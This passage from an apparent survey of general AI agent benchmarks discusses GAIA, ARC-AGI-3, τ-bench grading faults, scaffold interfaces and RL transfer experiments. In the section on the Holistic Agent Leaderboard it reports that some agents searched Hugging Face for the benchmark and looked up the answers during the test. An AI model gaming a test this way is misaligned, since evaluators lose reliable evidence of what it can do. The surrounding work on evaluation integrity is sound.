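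The drawback is that someone has to choose the domains and find the expertise to build each one. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 data suppliers to make GDPx, a dedicated benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law, biology and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing domains by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They chose the domains where they expect the most capable models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the progress of leading models, but a good score on GDPx is weak evidence about work in general. Coverage of each domain is also thin, at about 19 tasks.

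In a collection of benchmarks, specialists build each one, and the organisers can replace a benchmark that is no longer useful without discarding the rest. Separate scores also reveal differences that a single ranking hides. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model led Epoch AI's overall index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, which is the comparison a company needs when choosing a programming agent.

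However, a collection can only include domains that already have a benchmark, and developers have usually seen those benchmarks. A collection is better for a buyer who can list the fields that matter. To test agents in fields nobody has listed, either design needs at least one domain that developers haven't prepared for, which a collection can't get from published benchmarks.

### GAIA and its successor

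GAIA, which Mialon and colleagues released in 2023, is a set of 466 questions for testing general-purpose AI assistants. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial of acne patients, according to a US government website. Others require the assistant to read a spreadsheet or a picture, or to combine facts from several sources. Each answer is a number or a few words, so a program can grade it by comparing it with the correct answer. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%.

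GAIA publishes all its questions but withholds the answers to 300 of them. Developers can't copy those answers, but they can still read the questions, see which skills they require and work out the answers by hand. The 300 questions also resemble those with published answers, so GAIA has no held-out domain.

GAIA's breadth is mostly in subject matter. The questions cover medicine, history, sport and much else, but the task is always to find information and derive a short answer from it. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al.) lists GAIA as one of three benchmarks for web navigation, which describes the task better than "general assistant" does. An agent could do very well on GAIA without being able to change a booking or edit a document.

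Gaia2, which Meta released in 2025, requires agents to carry out requests, not just answer questions, on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. Events continue while the agent works, so a friend's reply may arrive halfway through a task and force a change of plan. *OmniaBench* (2026), by teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, lists 800 samples for Gaia2's core version and 1,120 for the full one, with 101 tools and seven categories of ability.

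Gaia2 has ten domains according to the same list. These are probably its ten "universes", each containing a different fictional person's data in the same apps. If so, they are ten sets of conditions within one domain, and tuning an agent on some of them would also prepare it for the rest. Gaia2 is more demanding than GAIA because agents must act and adapt, but it doesn't hold out a domain either.

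### Two collections of public benchmarks

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* combines nine existing benchmarks from four domains. The web benchmarks are GAIA, Online-Mind2Web and AssistantBench. The programming benchmarks are a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified and a set of problems from a programming competition. In the three science benchmarks, agents reproduce published results, analyse data and implement algorithms. The customer-service benchmark is the airline domain of τ-bench. Kapoor and colleagues looked for domains where developers were already building and deploying agents. This makes the leaderboard useful to people choosing an agent, but it excludes any domain that would be new to developers.

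To make results comparable, the researchers ran nine models 21,730 times for about $40,000, or a little under $2 per run. Previously, only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold. In most comparisons between low and high reasoning effort, the higher setting reduced accuracy. Higher spending often improved accuracy only a little. On the data-analysis benchmark, for example, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost.

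According to the logs, some agents also searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and looked for the answer there. An agent with web access can therefore find the answers to a published test while taking it, even if the test was new to both the model and its developer.

Most of the scaffolds in the study were made for one kind of work, such as competitive programming, reproducing research or operating a browser. A multi-purpose scaffold was used on only three of the nine benchmarks, one each in science, programming and customer service. GPT-5's nine scores therefore come from several agents built on the same model, whereas a general-purpose claim is about a single agent.

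General AgentBench meets that condition more fully. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, drew 496 problems from seven public datasets:

| Domain | Problems drawn |
|---|---|
| Search | 124 from BrowseComp, 65 from WebVoyager |
| Coding | 50 from SWE-bench Verified, 80 from Terminal-Bench |
| Reasoning | 75 from MathHay |
| Tool use | 50 from τ²-Bench, 52 from MCP-Bench |

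Ten models attempted each problem under two conditions. In the first, the agent had only the tools for that problem's domain. In the second, it had the tools for all the domains and had to work out from the request which ones it needed, as an assistant with real users would.

Every model's average was lower in the second condition, with relative losses ranging from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9% to 47.1%. Losses also varied by domain. GPT-5 still scored 64% on reasoning, but its score on the τ²-Bench problems fell from 60% to 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on both search datasets with the full set of tools, because tools from one domain can help in another. In one case Li and colleagues describe, an agent had to identify a particular language model. With web search alone, it needed six rounds to find a vague description, but with a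 tool from another dataset it could search a catalogue of models directly.

Both conditions used the same problems, so unfamiliar subject matter can't explain these losses. They come from having to work with longer instructions and choose among many more tools. General agents have to do both, and testing each domain separately doesn't measure this. But none of the four domains was new. Developers had long had access to all seven datasets, and two of them, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-Bench, are among the benchmarks that developers report most often. The models also date from 2025, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to how much current models would lose.

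### Hundreds of domains from one recipe

*OmniaBench* has far more domains and uses purpose-built environments instead of collecting published problems. Its taxonomy divides 90 broad domains into 354 narrower ones. Of the narrower domains, the 101 for consumers come from app store categories. The 186 for businesses and 67 for employees are based on industry classifications and existing collections of professional tasks.

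For each narrow domain, a web agent gathered information about real products and how people use them, and human reviewers refined it. The designers then turned this information into a small Python simulation with its own records, rules and tools, averaging 65 tools each. They generated tasks for it, for example by finding chains of tools in which one tool's output feeds the next and writing a user request that requires the whole chain. They ran the tasks to check that they worked, and human annotators selected the best. This produced 1,431 tasks, about four per narrow domain, including a harder subset of 644.

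Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.1%, effectively a tie, since each score on the harder subset has a standard error of about 2 points. According to *OmniaBench*, the models were persistently weak at planning, keeping to constraints and changing course after a mistake.

The individual environments were new to any model finished before the benchmark's release, but most of the subject areas were not, because developers prepare agents for popular apps and major industries. The environments also share a format. Whether a request concerns a hospital or a warehouse, the agent receives it as text and responds by calling tools in a Python simulation. A developer who copied the method for building these environments could generate thousands of them for practice, and the official ones might then differ little from what the agent had already seen. Chollet made this objection to video-game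 benchmarks whose levels come from a program that developers can run themselves.

Using the taxonomy, the designers could easily keep 18 of the 90 broad domains private, together with every narrower domain under them, and publish the other 72. The harder subset doesn't hold out domains, since it selects tasks by difficulty. Even if broad domains were held out, the private tasks would have the same form as the public ones, so they would test new subject matter more than new kinds of work.

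### A new game every time

Unlike benchmarks that sample real work, ARC-AGI-3 uses only environments that its designers invented so that nobody could have practised them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each environment is a game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, find that some cells stop it, and eventually guess that the block has to reach a certain place. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. The games avoid words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so that knowledge from text is of little use.

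The designers also tried to make the games differ from each other. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two of the games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If separate solutions took 200 lines each, a single program of 200 lines or fewer that solved both would mean the games were probably too similar.

The benchmark has 135 games in three sets. The 25 public games show people what the benchmark is like and are easier than the others. The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. The Foundation guards the 55 fully private games more closely and uses them for its annual competition. Both private sets use a wider range of rules than the public one, with little overlap.

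This arrangement is a response to problems with the first two ARC benchmarks, which consisted of grid puzzles. Their official test puzzles were private but resembled the public ones, so developers could generate and train on millions of similar puzzles. The Foundation suspects some did, perhaps without intending to target the benchmark. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the colour that ARC assigns to each number, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

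Scores on the public games mean very little. To show this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, much like the lookup table for τ-bench. Subtler preparation can also inflate scores. Researchers at Duke University built a scaffold while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth game the model scored 0% with or without it.

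### Scoring against first-time players

Agents score by solving levels in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for the level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, testers stop the agent at five times the baseline, when it would score only 4%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Agents earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, which can make up for slower levels but can't raise a game's score above 100%.

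Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels,

game score = (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*),

with a score of 0 for every unfinished level. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

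The baseline comes from members of the public who played each game once, without instructions, at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved all the levels of each game, though up to eight of the ten may have failed. About half of those who completed a level only matched the baseline number of actions or needed more. A typical person playing all the games would score well below 100%.

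### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

Much of the change came from how testers ran the models. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down after each move and loses its private reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The Foundation now reports results both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores as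 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. The standard scores for October and November below come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
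| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The higher scores are probably the better guide to how well these models learn a new game, because the human players could remember their own reasoning and the memory features are part of the developers' ordinary products, not built for ARC. The standard set-up is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and the ranking there is different, with Fable 5.2 in first place.

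With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. People are still much cheaper, at about $13 per attempt before bonuses, compared with about $340 per game for Astra's 99.9% run.

These results are good evidence that the leading models can learn unfamiliar games, but it is less clear that the games are an unfamiliar domain. Developers have known the format since the Foundation released three games in July 2025, and preparing for it raises scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the 2026 competition from a freely available Qwen model. Its agents try short batches of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.6%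 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general model not built for the competition, scored 5.8% on the semi-private games in October.

Under the four-level scheme, ARC-AGI-3 holds out tasks within one domain, learning grid games without instructions. It does this more thoroughly than Mind2Web or WebArena because the rules and goals change from game to game. It would hold out a whole domain only for agents whose developers had never prepared for such games. The Foundation recognises the difference and tries to keep systems built for ARC off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what a commercial model was trained on.

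Private games at least prevent developers from tuning directly on the test. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%. Their scaffold writes each game's rules as a program and checks them against past moves. If a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the figure somewhat. Others reached 100% on the same games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. ARC Prize (2026) also reported one competitor's warning that results on the public games were an unreliable guide to the leaderboard.

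### Games and unfamiliar work

An agent may face a problem at work that resembles an ARC game. For example, if it has to use an accounting program with no manual, it can edit one entry, see which totals change, and infer how the program calculates them. Real software tests this ability poorly because the agent may already know the program from its training data. Invented games separate learning from prior knowledge much better.

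But the games also remove much of what makes unfamiliar work difficult. An agent using the accounting program has to interpret written labels and error messages. A manager may give it a vague or contradictory goal, and a wrong entry may go unnoticed until the end of the year. In the games, nothing changes unless the player acts, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and completing a level confirms that the player has understood the goal. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

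Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores rose much more on new games than on realistic computer work. The standard score on ARC-AGI-3, which uses the games, rose by 55 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday computer work, rose by only about 7 points, from 65.7% to 72.6%. Part of the difference is that OSWorld scores had less room to rise. Astra also took about half as long per OSWorld task.

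Results from other models show that neither kind of success guarantees the other. GPT-5.5 could do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, yet the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it completed 6.3% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. Those projects include architecture, video and data analysis, where an agent can draw on existing knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games is perfect, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested, including Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

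These results don't show whether scores on the games predict success at *unfamiliar* work, because nobody sorted the freelance projects or Epoch's tasks by how familiar they were to the models. A direct test would give models some jobs that their developers had prepared them for and some that they hadn't. If the games measure a general ability to learn, ARC-AGI-3 scores should predict results on the second group better than on the first.

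Designers could also apply ARC-AGI-3's method to workplace tasks instead of games. They could invent companies with their own software, documents and procedures, publish a few as examples, and keep the rest private and deliberately different from the published ones. People who had never used the software would provide the baseline. This baseline would cost much more than ARC-AGI-3's, because learning an unfamiliar job can take days, while ARC-AGI-3's human players typically spent about seven minutes on a game.

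## Connecting one agent to many benchmarks

A benchmark set in invented companies would also need software to connect each agent to it. A new employee can read a handbook, answer a customer and fill in a form, but an agent can only do what its scaffold has code for. If the connection is faulty, an agent can score badly in a new domain for reasons unrelated to how general it is.

### Chat turns, clicks and shell commands

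*Ready For General Agents?*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article, compares the code that three benchmarks use to run an agent. τ-bench passes the agent a customer's message or a tool's result, and the agent must return its next message. WebArena passes it the session history, and the agent must return a browser action, such as a click or a scroll. Terminal-Bench gives it an environment where it can run shell commands. An agent written for one benchmark may therefore lack the actions another requires. For example, a web agent written for WebArena has no way to talk to a customer in τ-bench.

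The benchmarks also differ in the infrastructure they need. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. WebArena runs one set of websites for all its problems, while SWE-bench starts a separate software environment for each. OSWorld needs a virtual computer, which the agent controls through mouse coordinates and keystrokes. GAIA supplies questions and files but no tools, so whoever runs it has to build the web search and the PDF reader, and the score depends partly on how well those tools work.

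Connecting ten agents to nine benchmarks takes 90 connections if every pairing needs its own, but only 19 with a common interface, because each agent and each benchmark then needs just one. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. Lacoste and colleagues count more than 300 agent benchmarks and say that many remain little known because they are so hard to set up.

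### What a connection can give away

Whoever writes the connection between an agent and a benchmark has to study the benchmark first, and can easily tell the agent more than it needs to know. SWE-bench, for example, has no standard instructions on how to solve an issue or what form the solution should take, so each user writes their own. One user might ask only for a repaired program, while another might also tell the agent to reproduce the fault first and look for related tests, which is advice on how to succeed. Both would report the result as a SWE-bench score.

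In τ-bench, some of the instructions appear only in the prompt of the benchmark's own chat agent. They tell the model to follow the airline's policy, to either send a message or call a tool in each turn, but never both, and to produce output in a particular format. An agent that works by writing short programs can't follow all of these instructions as written. Whoever connects such an agent to the benchmark has to decide which instructions are part of the task and which apply only to the chat agent.

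At worst, a connection contains test samples, as τ-bench's official scaffold did. Connections can also lower a score. AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, instructs agents to return a blank if they can't find the answer. Kapoor and colleagues ran it with a scaffold that instructed the model to return an answer anyway and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader treated as their answer.

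### Five kinds of evaluation

An ICLR Blogposts article sorts evaluations into five levels according to what a researcher can change while keeping the rest the same. These five levels are separate from the four levels of generality.

| Kind of evaluation | What can vary | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only skill test | Model | GSM8K, HotPotQA, BFCL |
| Interactive benchmark | Model | τ-bench, WebArena, SWE-bench |
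| Shared harness | Model and benchmark | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
| Shared protocol | Model, benchmark and agent | BrowserGym, Harbor |
| General agent evaluation | Model, benchmark, agent and protocol | None when the article appeared |

A text-only test gives the model a prompt and grades its reply. It can show that a model chooses the right tool, but not that it can recover when the tool returns an error. An interactive benchmark tests this recovery, usually with an agent written for that benchmark. A shared harness runs several interactive benchmarks the same way, so it is easy to swap models, but each benchmark keeps its own agent.

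A protocol is an agreed format for exchanging actions and observations. BrowserGym provides one for web tasks and Harbor one for the command line, so an agent that uses either format can run on all the benchmarks that share it. An agent designed for a different format needs its actions and observations translated, and a low score may be due to the translation. The fifth kind would let each agent work in its usual way on every benchmark.

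The boundaries are less strict than they appear in the table. For example, the multi-purpose scaffold in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran on three benchmarks. According to ICLR Blogposts, Harbor can't test Claude Code, a programming agent, as its maker Anthropic intended. But Lacoste and colleagues describe Harbor as designed to run complete agents, including Claude Code, and to let users configure tool connections for each problem.

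The fifth kind is also no longer entirely missing. Lacoste and colleagues describe Exgentic, a framework that translates between an agent's usual interface and a benchmark's, so that neither has to change internally. Under their own proposal, CUBE, designers would package a benchmark once in a standard form that any compatible testing platform can run. CUBE was at an early stage in March 2026, with nine benchmarks. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that monitor web pages over long periods, requires only that a web agent start from a shell command and exit when it has finished.

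### General agents against specialised ones

ICLR Blogposts argue that simple general agents already come close to specialised ones at much lower cost, and give two comparisons:

| Benchmark | Agent | Model | Score | Cost per problem | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTA Bench | ASTA-v0 (specialised) | Five older models | 53% | $3.40 | Over 13,768 |
| ASTA Bench | ReAct (general) | GPT-5 | 44% | $0.31 | 358 |
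| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Agent (specialised) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 67% | About $2.50 | 4,161 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mini SWE-Agent (general) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 65% | $0.37 | 131 |

ASTA Bench tests scientific research agents. ReAct, a simple loop in which a model reasons, acts and reads the result, cost about an eleventh as much as ASTA-v0 and scored nine points lower. But ReAct ran on GPT-5, while ASTA-v0 combined Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A better model may have made up for a weaker scaffold, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure what ReAct loses by being general.

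The SWE-bench pair is a fairer comparison because both agents used the same model. Their scores differ by two points, or ten problems out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so the specialised agent may not be better. The result shows that a small scaffold is enough for software repair, but not that the same scaffold would do well in other domains.

Kapoor and colleagues found a larger penalty for generality when they compared their multi-purpose scaffold with purpose-built ones using the same models. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the purpose-built scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. On their reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, it did better in 11 of 12.

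Later results on CORE-Bench suggest that general scaffolds may not always carry that penalty. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 33% for the model with the multi-purpose scaffold and 42% with the purpose-built one. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried the same model with a scaffold based on Claude Code, which Anthropic built for general programming. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that this combination scored 78%, and 95% after the leaderboard's team corrected grading errors and removed one impossible problem.

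With the older Claude Opus 4.1, however, the purpose-built scaffold beat Claude Code by almost ten points. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models hold back stronger ones. In either case, which scaffold scores higher depends on how well it suits the model. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Harness-Bench* that no scaffold was best for all ten models they tested.

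### The general agent whose work went ungraded

Kapoor and colleagues also ran their general-purpose scaffold on τ-bench's airline problems, where it appeared to do very badly. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning, scored 18% with that scaffold and 56% with one written for the benchmark, according to the public results page, *TAU-bench Airline*.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, November 2026) traced much of the gap to the grading. Pooled over nine models that had run with both scaffolds, the general agent trailed by 13 points on the 41 of 50 problems whose correct solution reads or changes the airline's database.

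τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one only after a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a marker that means the conversation is over. The purpose-built agent takes part in the conversation turn by turn, so it nearly always reaches one of these endings. The general agent works through the job in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. Usually the customer doesn't answer with the marker, so the grader never runs and the leaderboard stores a zero.

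The grader had run on 98% of the purpose-built agent's conversations but only 51% of the general agent's. If a grader runs on a share *g* of conversations and the recorded success rate is *s*, the true rate could be from *s* to *s* + (1 − *g*). With a recorded rate of 30%, the general agent's true rate could have been from 30% to 79%.

To narrow this down, Liu replayed the general agent's recorded actions in a copy of the airline's system and applied the benchmark's own grading rule, without rerunning any model. The general agent's pooled success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the two scaffolds tied.

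| Model | Purpose-built agent | General agent, as published | General agent, fully graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

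The general agent still trails with seven of the nine models, but it leads by about ten points with the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the pooled result is a tie. Most of the seven deficits are a few points and could be due to chance, since each of the general agent's scores is based on 40 to 82 conversations. The deficit with o3 is larger, at 11 points.

Most of the improvement also comes from problems that only require the agent to look something up. The benchmark passes these whenever the database ends up unchanged, so an agent can pass without doing anything useful. This makes the scores less meaningful, but the comparison is still fair because the same rule applies to the purpose-built agent. On problems that require a change to the database, the general agent improved only from 28% to 33%. These gains are real, because the agent made the required change in all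 23 newly passed conversations.

Even the corrected comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. The purpose-built agent has the airline's policy in its instructions, while the general agent has to open a file to read it, and the two have different step limits. The problems are also doubtful, since *τ-bench (airline, original)*, another of the leaderboard's pages, lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50.

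Liu found two further errors in the leaderboard's records. Its logs listed the grader's actions as the agent's in 68% of airline conversations, so in 58 cases an agent that had called no tools appeared to have carried out the whole correct solution. The leaderboard had also counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of 134 runs but left 46 correct. Because the double counting affected some scaffolds more than others, it casts doubt on the leaderboard's earlier finding that the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

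Liu reported all three errors on 3 September 2026. The maintainers reproduced them from their own archive and added notices dated 5 October to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the general agent's scores as a lower bound, not directly comparable with the purpose-built agent's. As of 3 November, the scores and logs had not changed, and τ-bench's maintainers had not replied to a report about the code that mixes the grader's actions with the agent's.

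### What to standardise and what to keep from the agent

A low score is evidence of limited generality only if the agents being compared had the same model, the same limits on steps and spending, and the same access to the customer's messages and the company's rules. The benchmark also needs a clear signal that the agent has finished, one that doesn't depend on someone else's reply. SentinelBench ends the job when the agent's program exits, and under that rule the general airline agent's closing message would have been enough to end the job. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of attempts the grader reached, which would have exposed the fault at once.

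Designers can check a connection before blaming an agent for a poor result. Lacoste and colleagues require every CUBE benchmark to include a scripted agent guaranteed to solve a few sample problems, so users can confirm that correct work earns full marks. This wouldn't necessarily have caught the airline fault, because a script that ended each conversation in the expected way would have passed. The script has to use the same connection as the agent being tested and end in the same way.

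Agents can receive different information even when the format is standardised. Many agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools and data, but often only in part. In a comparison published in ICLR Blogposts, Claude Code could read documents supplied through MCP, while OpenAI's Codex CLI supported only MCP tools. If a benchmark supplied its airline policy as an MCP document, Claude Code would know the rules, but Codex CLI might not.

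The connection should give the agent its goal, its available actions, an explanation of their results and the location of the documentation. ICLR Blogposts proposes leaving out strategy advice and measuring how efficiently agents discover the rest. The connection must also withhold information meant for the people running the test. For instance, CUBE can supply correct answers and the grader's code to help researchers diagnose failures, and a badly designed connection could pass these on to the agent.

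Ideally, the agent's developer would write one side of the connection before seeing the benchmark, and the benchmark's designer would write the other without a particular agent in mind. A shared interface makes this possible, but developers will then practise on it, so a new benchmark that uses it will test new tasks in a familiar format. ICLR Blogposts advise against settling on a single protocol yet, partly because researchers may want to compare the protocols themselves.

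Even when a general agent is properly connected to a benchmark, a researcher still needs to know how it compares with specialists on familiar work. Suppose it trails them by 10 points in domains its developer prepared it for, and by 30 points in an unfamiliar domain that the specialists were built for. A weaker scaffold may account for 10 of those 30 points. The other 20 are better evidence that the agent depends on preparation, provided that specialists have a similar advantage over unspecialised agents in both kinds of domain.

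## What agents lose when tests move further from training

The gaps of 10 and 30 points in that example are invented, but researchers can measure real ones if they train the agents themselves, because they then know what they have added to the development set. Let *s*(*A*, *B*) be a model's score in environment *B* after training in environment *A*, and *s*(0, *B*) its score there before any of this training. Two differences matter:

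side effect = *s*(*A*, *B*) − *s*(0, *B*)

shortfall = *s*(*B*, *B*) − *s*(*A*, *B*)

The side effect is positive if practising in *A* helped the agent in *B*. The shortfall is how much worse the agent does in *B* than one that practised there. An agent can benefit from practising in *A* and still have a large shortfall.

### One environment for training, three for testing

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the behaviour behind its successes more likely. They used WebShop, the household benchmark ALFWorld, the laboratory benchmark ScienceWorld, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without trapping it. Each run trained the model in one environment for 150 steps and tested it in all four. These are the success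 rates, averaged over three runs:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training raised the score in the practised environment by an average of 36 points. All 12 scores in the other environments fell, by an average of 4 points, which makes the average shortfall 41 points. The losses were not consistently smaller in environments that seemed more like the practised one. ALFWorld training lowered the ScienceWorld score more than WebShop or Sokoban training did, even though ScienceWorld requires much the same handling of objects as ALFWorld, in a laboratory instead of a home.

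Most of these environments were not fully held out. The original model solved almost nothing in ScienceWorld, so Liu and colleagues first trained it on expert demonstrations from that environment, mixed with its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Only Sokoban stayed out of the development set. They also started from another model that had been trained only in WebShop, for 20 steps, which gives a cleaner test. After full WebShop training, this model's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 25.8% to 10.8%, while its Sokoban score hardly changed.

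The demonstrations reduced the drop in scores on the environments they covered. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without demonstrations, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model with them. The effect reversed on Sokoban, which the demonstrations did not cover. Training on WebShop cut the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with demonstrations and did not change it in the model without them.

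### What kept other skills intact

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that are associated with smaller losses in other environments. They measured the length of the text describing each situation and the number of steps the agent takes, counting a failure as 50 steps. Training on Sokoban and ScienceWorld led to the smallest losses, and both have long descriptions and need long plans. WebShop has long descriptions but needs shorter plans, and ALFWorld's descriptions are only about half as long as the others'.

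Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, and the difference in planning between ALFWorld (42.0 steps) and Sokoban (44.0) is small. ALFWorld training also produced the largest gain in its own environment, so it may simply have changed the model most. To check this, Liu and colleagues doubled the Sokoban training. The gain in Sokoban rose to 68 points, more than ALFWorld's 61, but the average loss in other environments was still smaller, at 4.7 points compared with 6.7 for ALFWorld training.

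An intervention gives better evidence about the descriptions. In half of the training attempts, the researchers added irrelevant text to what the model saw, such as a description of a monitor in an ALFWorld room displaying a random shopping page. Across both starting models, 11 of 15 scores in other environments rose and three fell. The WebShop-trained model's ALFWorld score rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, higher than before its WebShop training.

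Written reasoning sometimes made a much larger difference. After ALFWorld training, the model with demonstrations scored 30.5% in WebShop if it reasoned step by step before acting, and 1.0% if it trained and acted without reasoning. In the model without demonstrations, turning reasoning off raised the ALFWorld score from 73% to 77% but lowered the WebShop score from 15.2% to 0.8%. A developer who tested only on new ALFWorld problems would therefore have chosen the version that scored 0.8% in WebShop. But WebShop-trained models did somewhat better in Sokoban without reasoning.

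### Opposite side effects, similar shortfalls

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar experiment with the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. Their five environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in the game Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). Of the 40 scores in unpractised environments, 28 rose, and the average score rose by just over 3 points for each model.

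The two studies used different models, starting points and settings, so it's hard to say why one found small losses and the other small gains. Their shortfalls were much more similar. Training raised scores in the practised environment by 51 points for the smaller Qwen model and 41 for the larger, so the average shortfalls were 47 and 38 points, close to the 41 for Llama.

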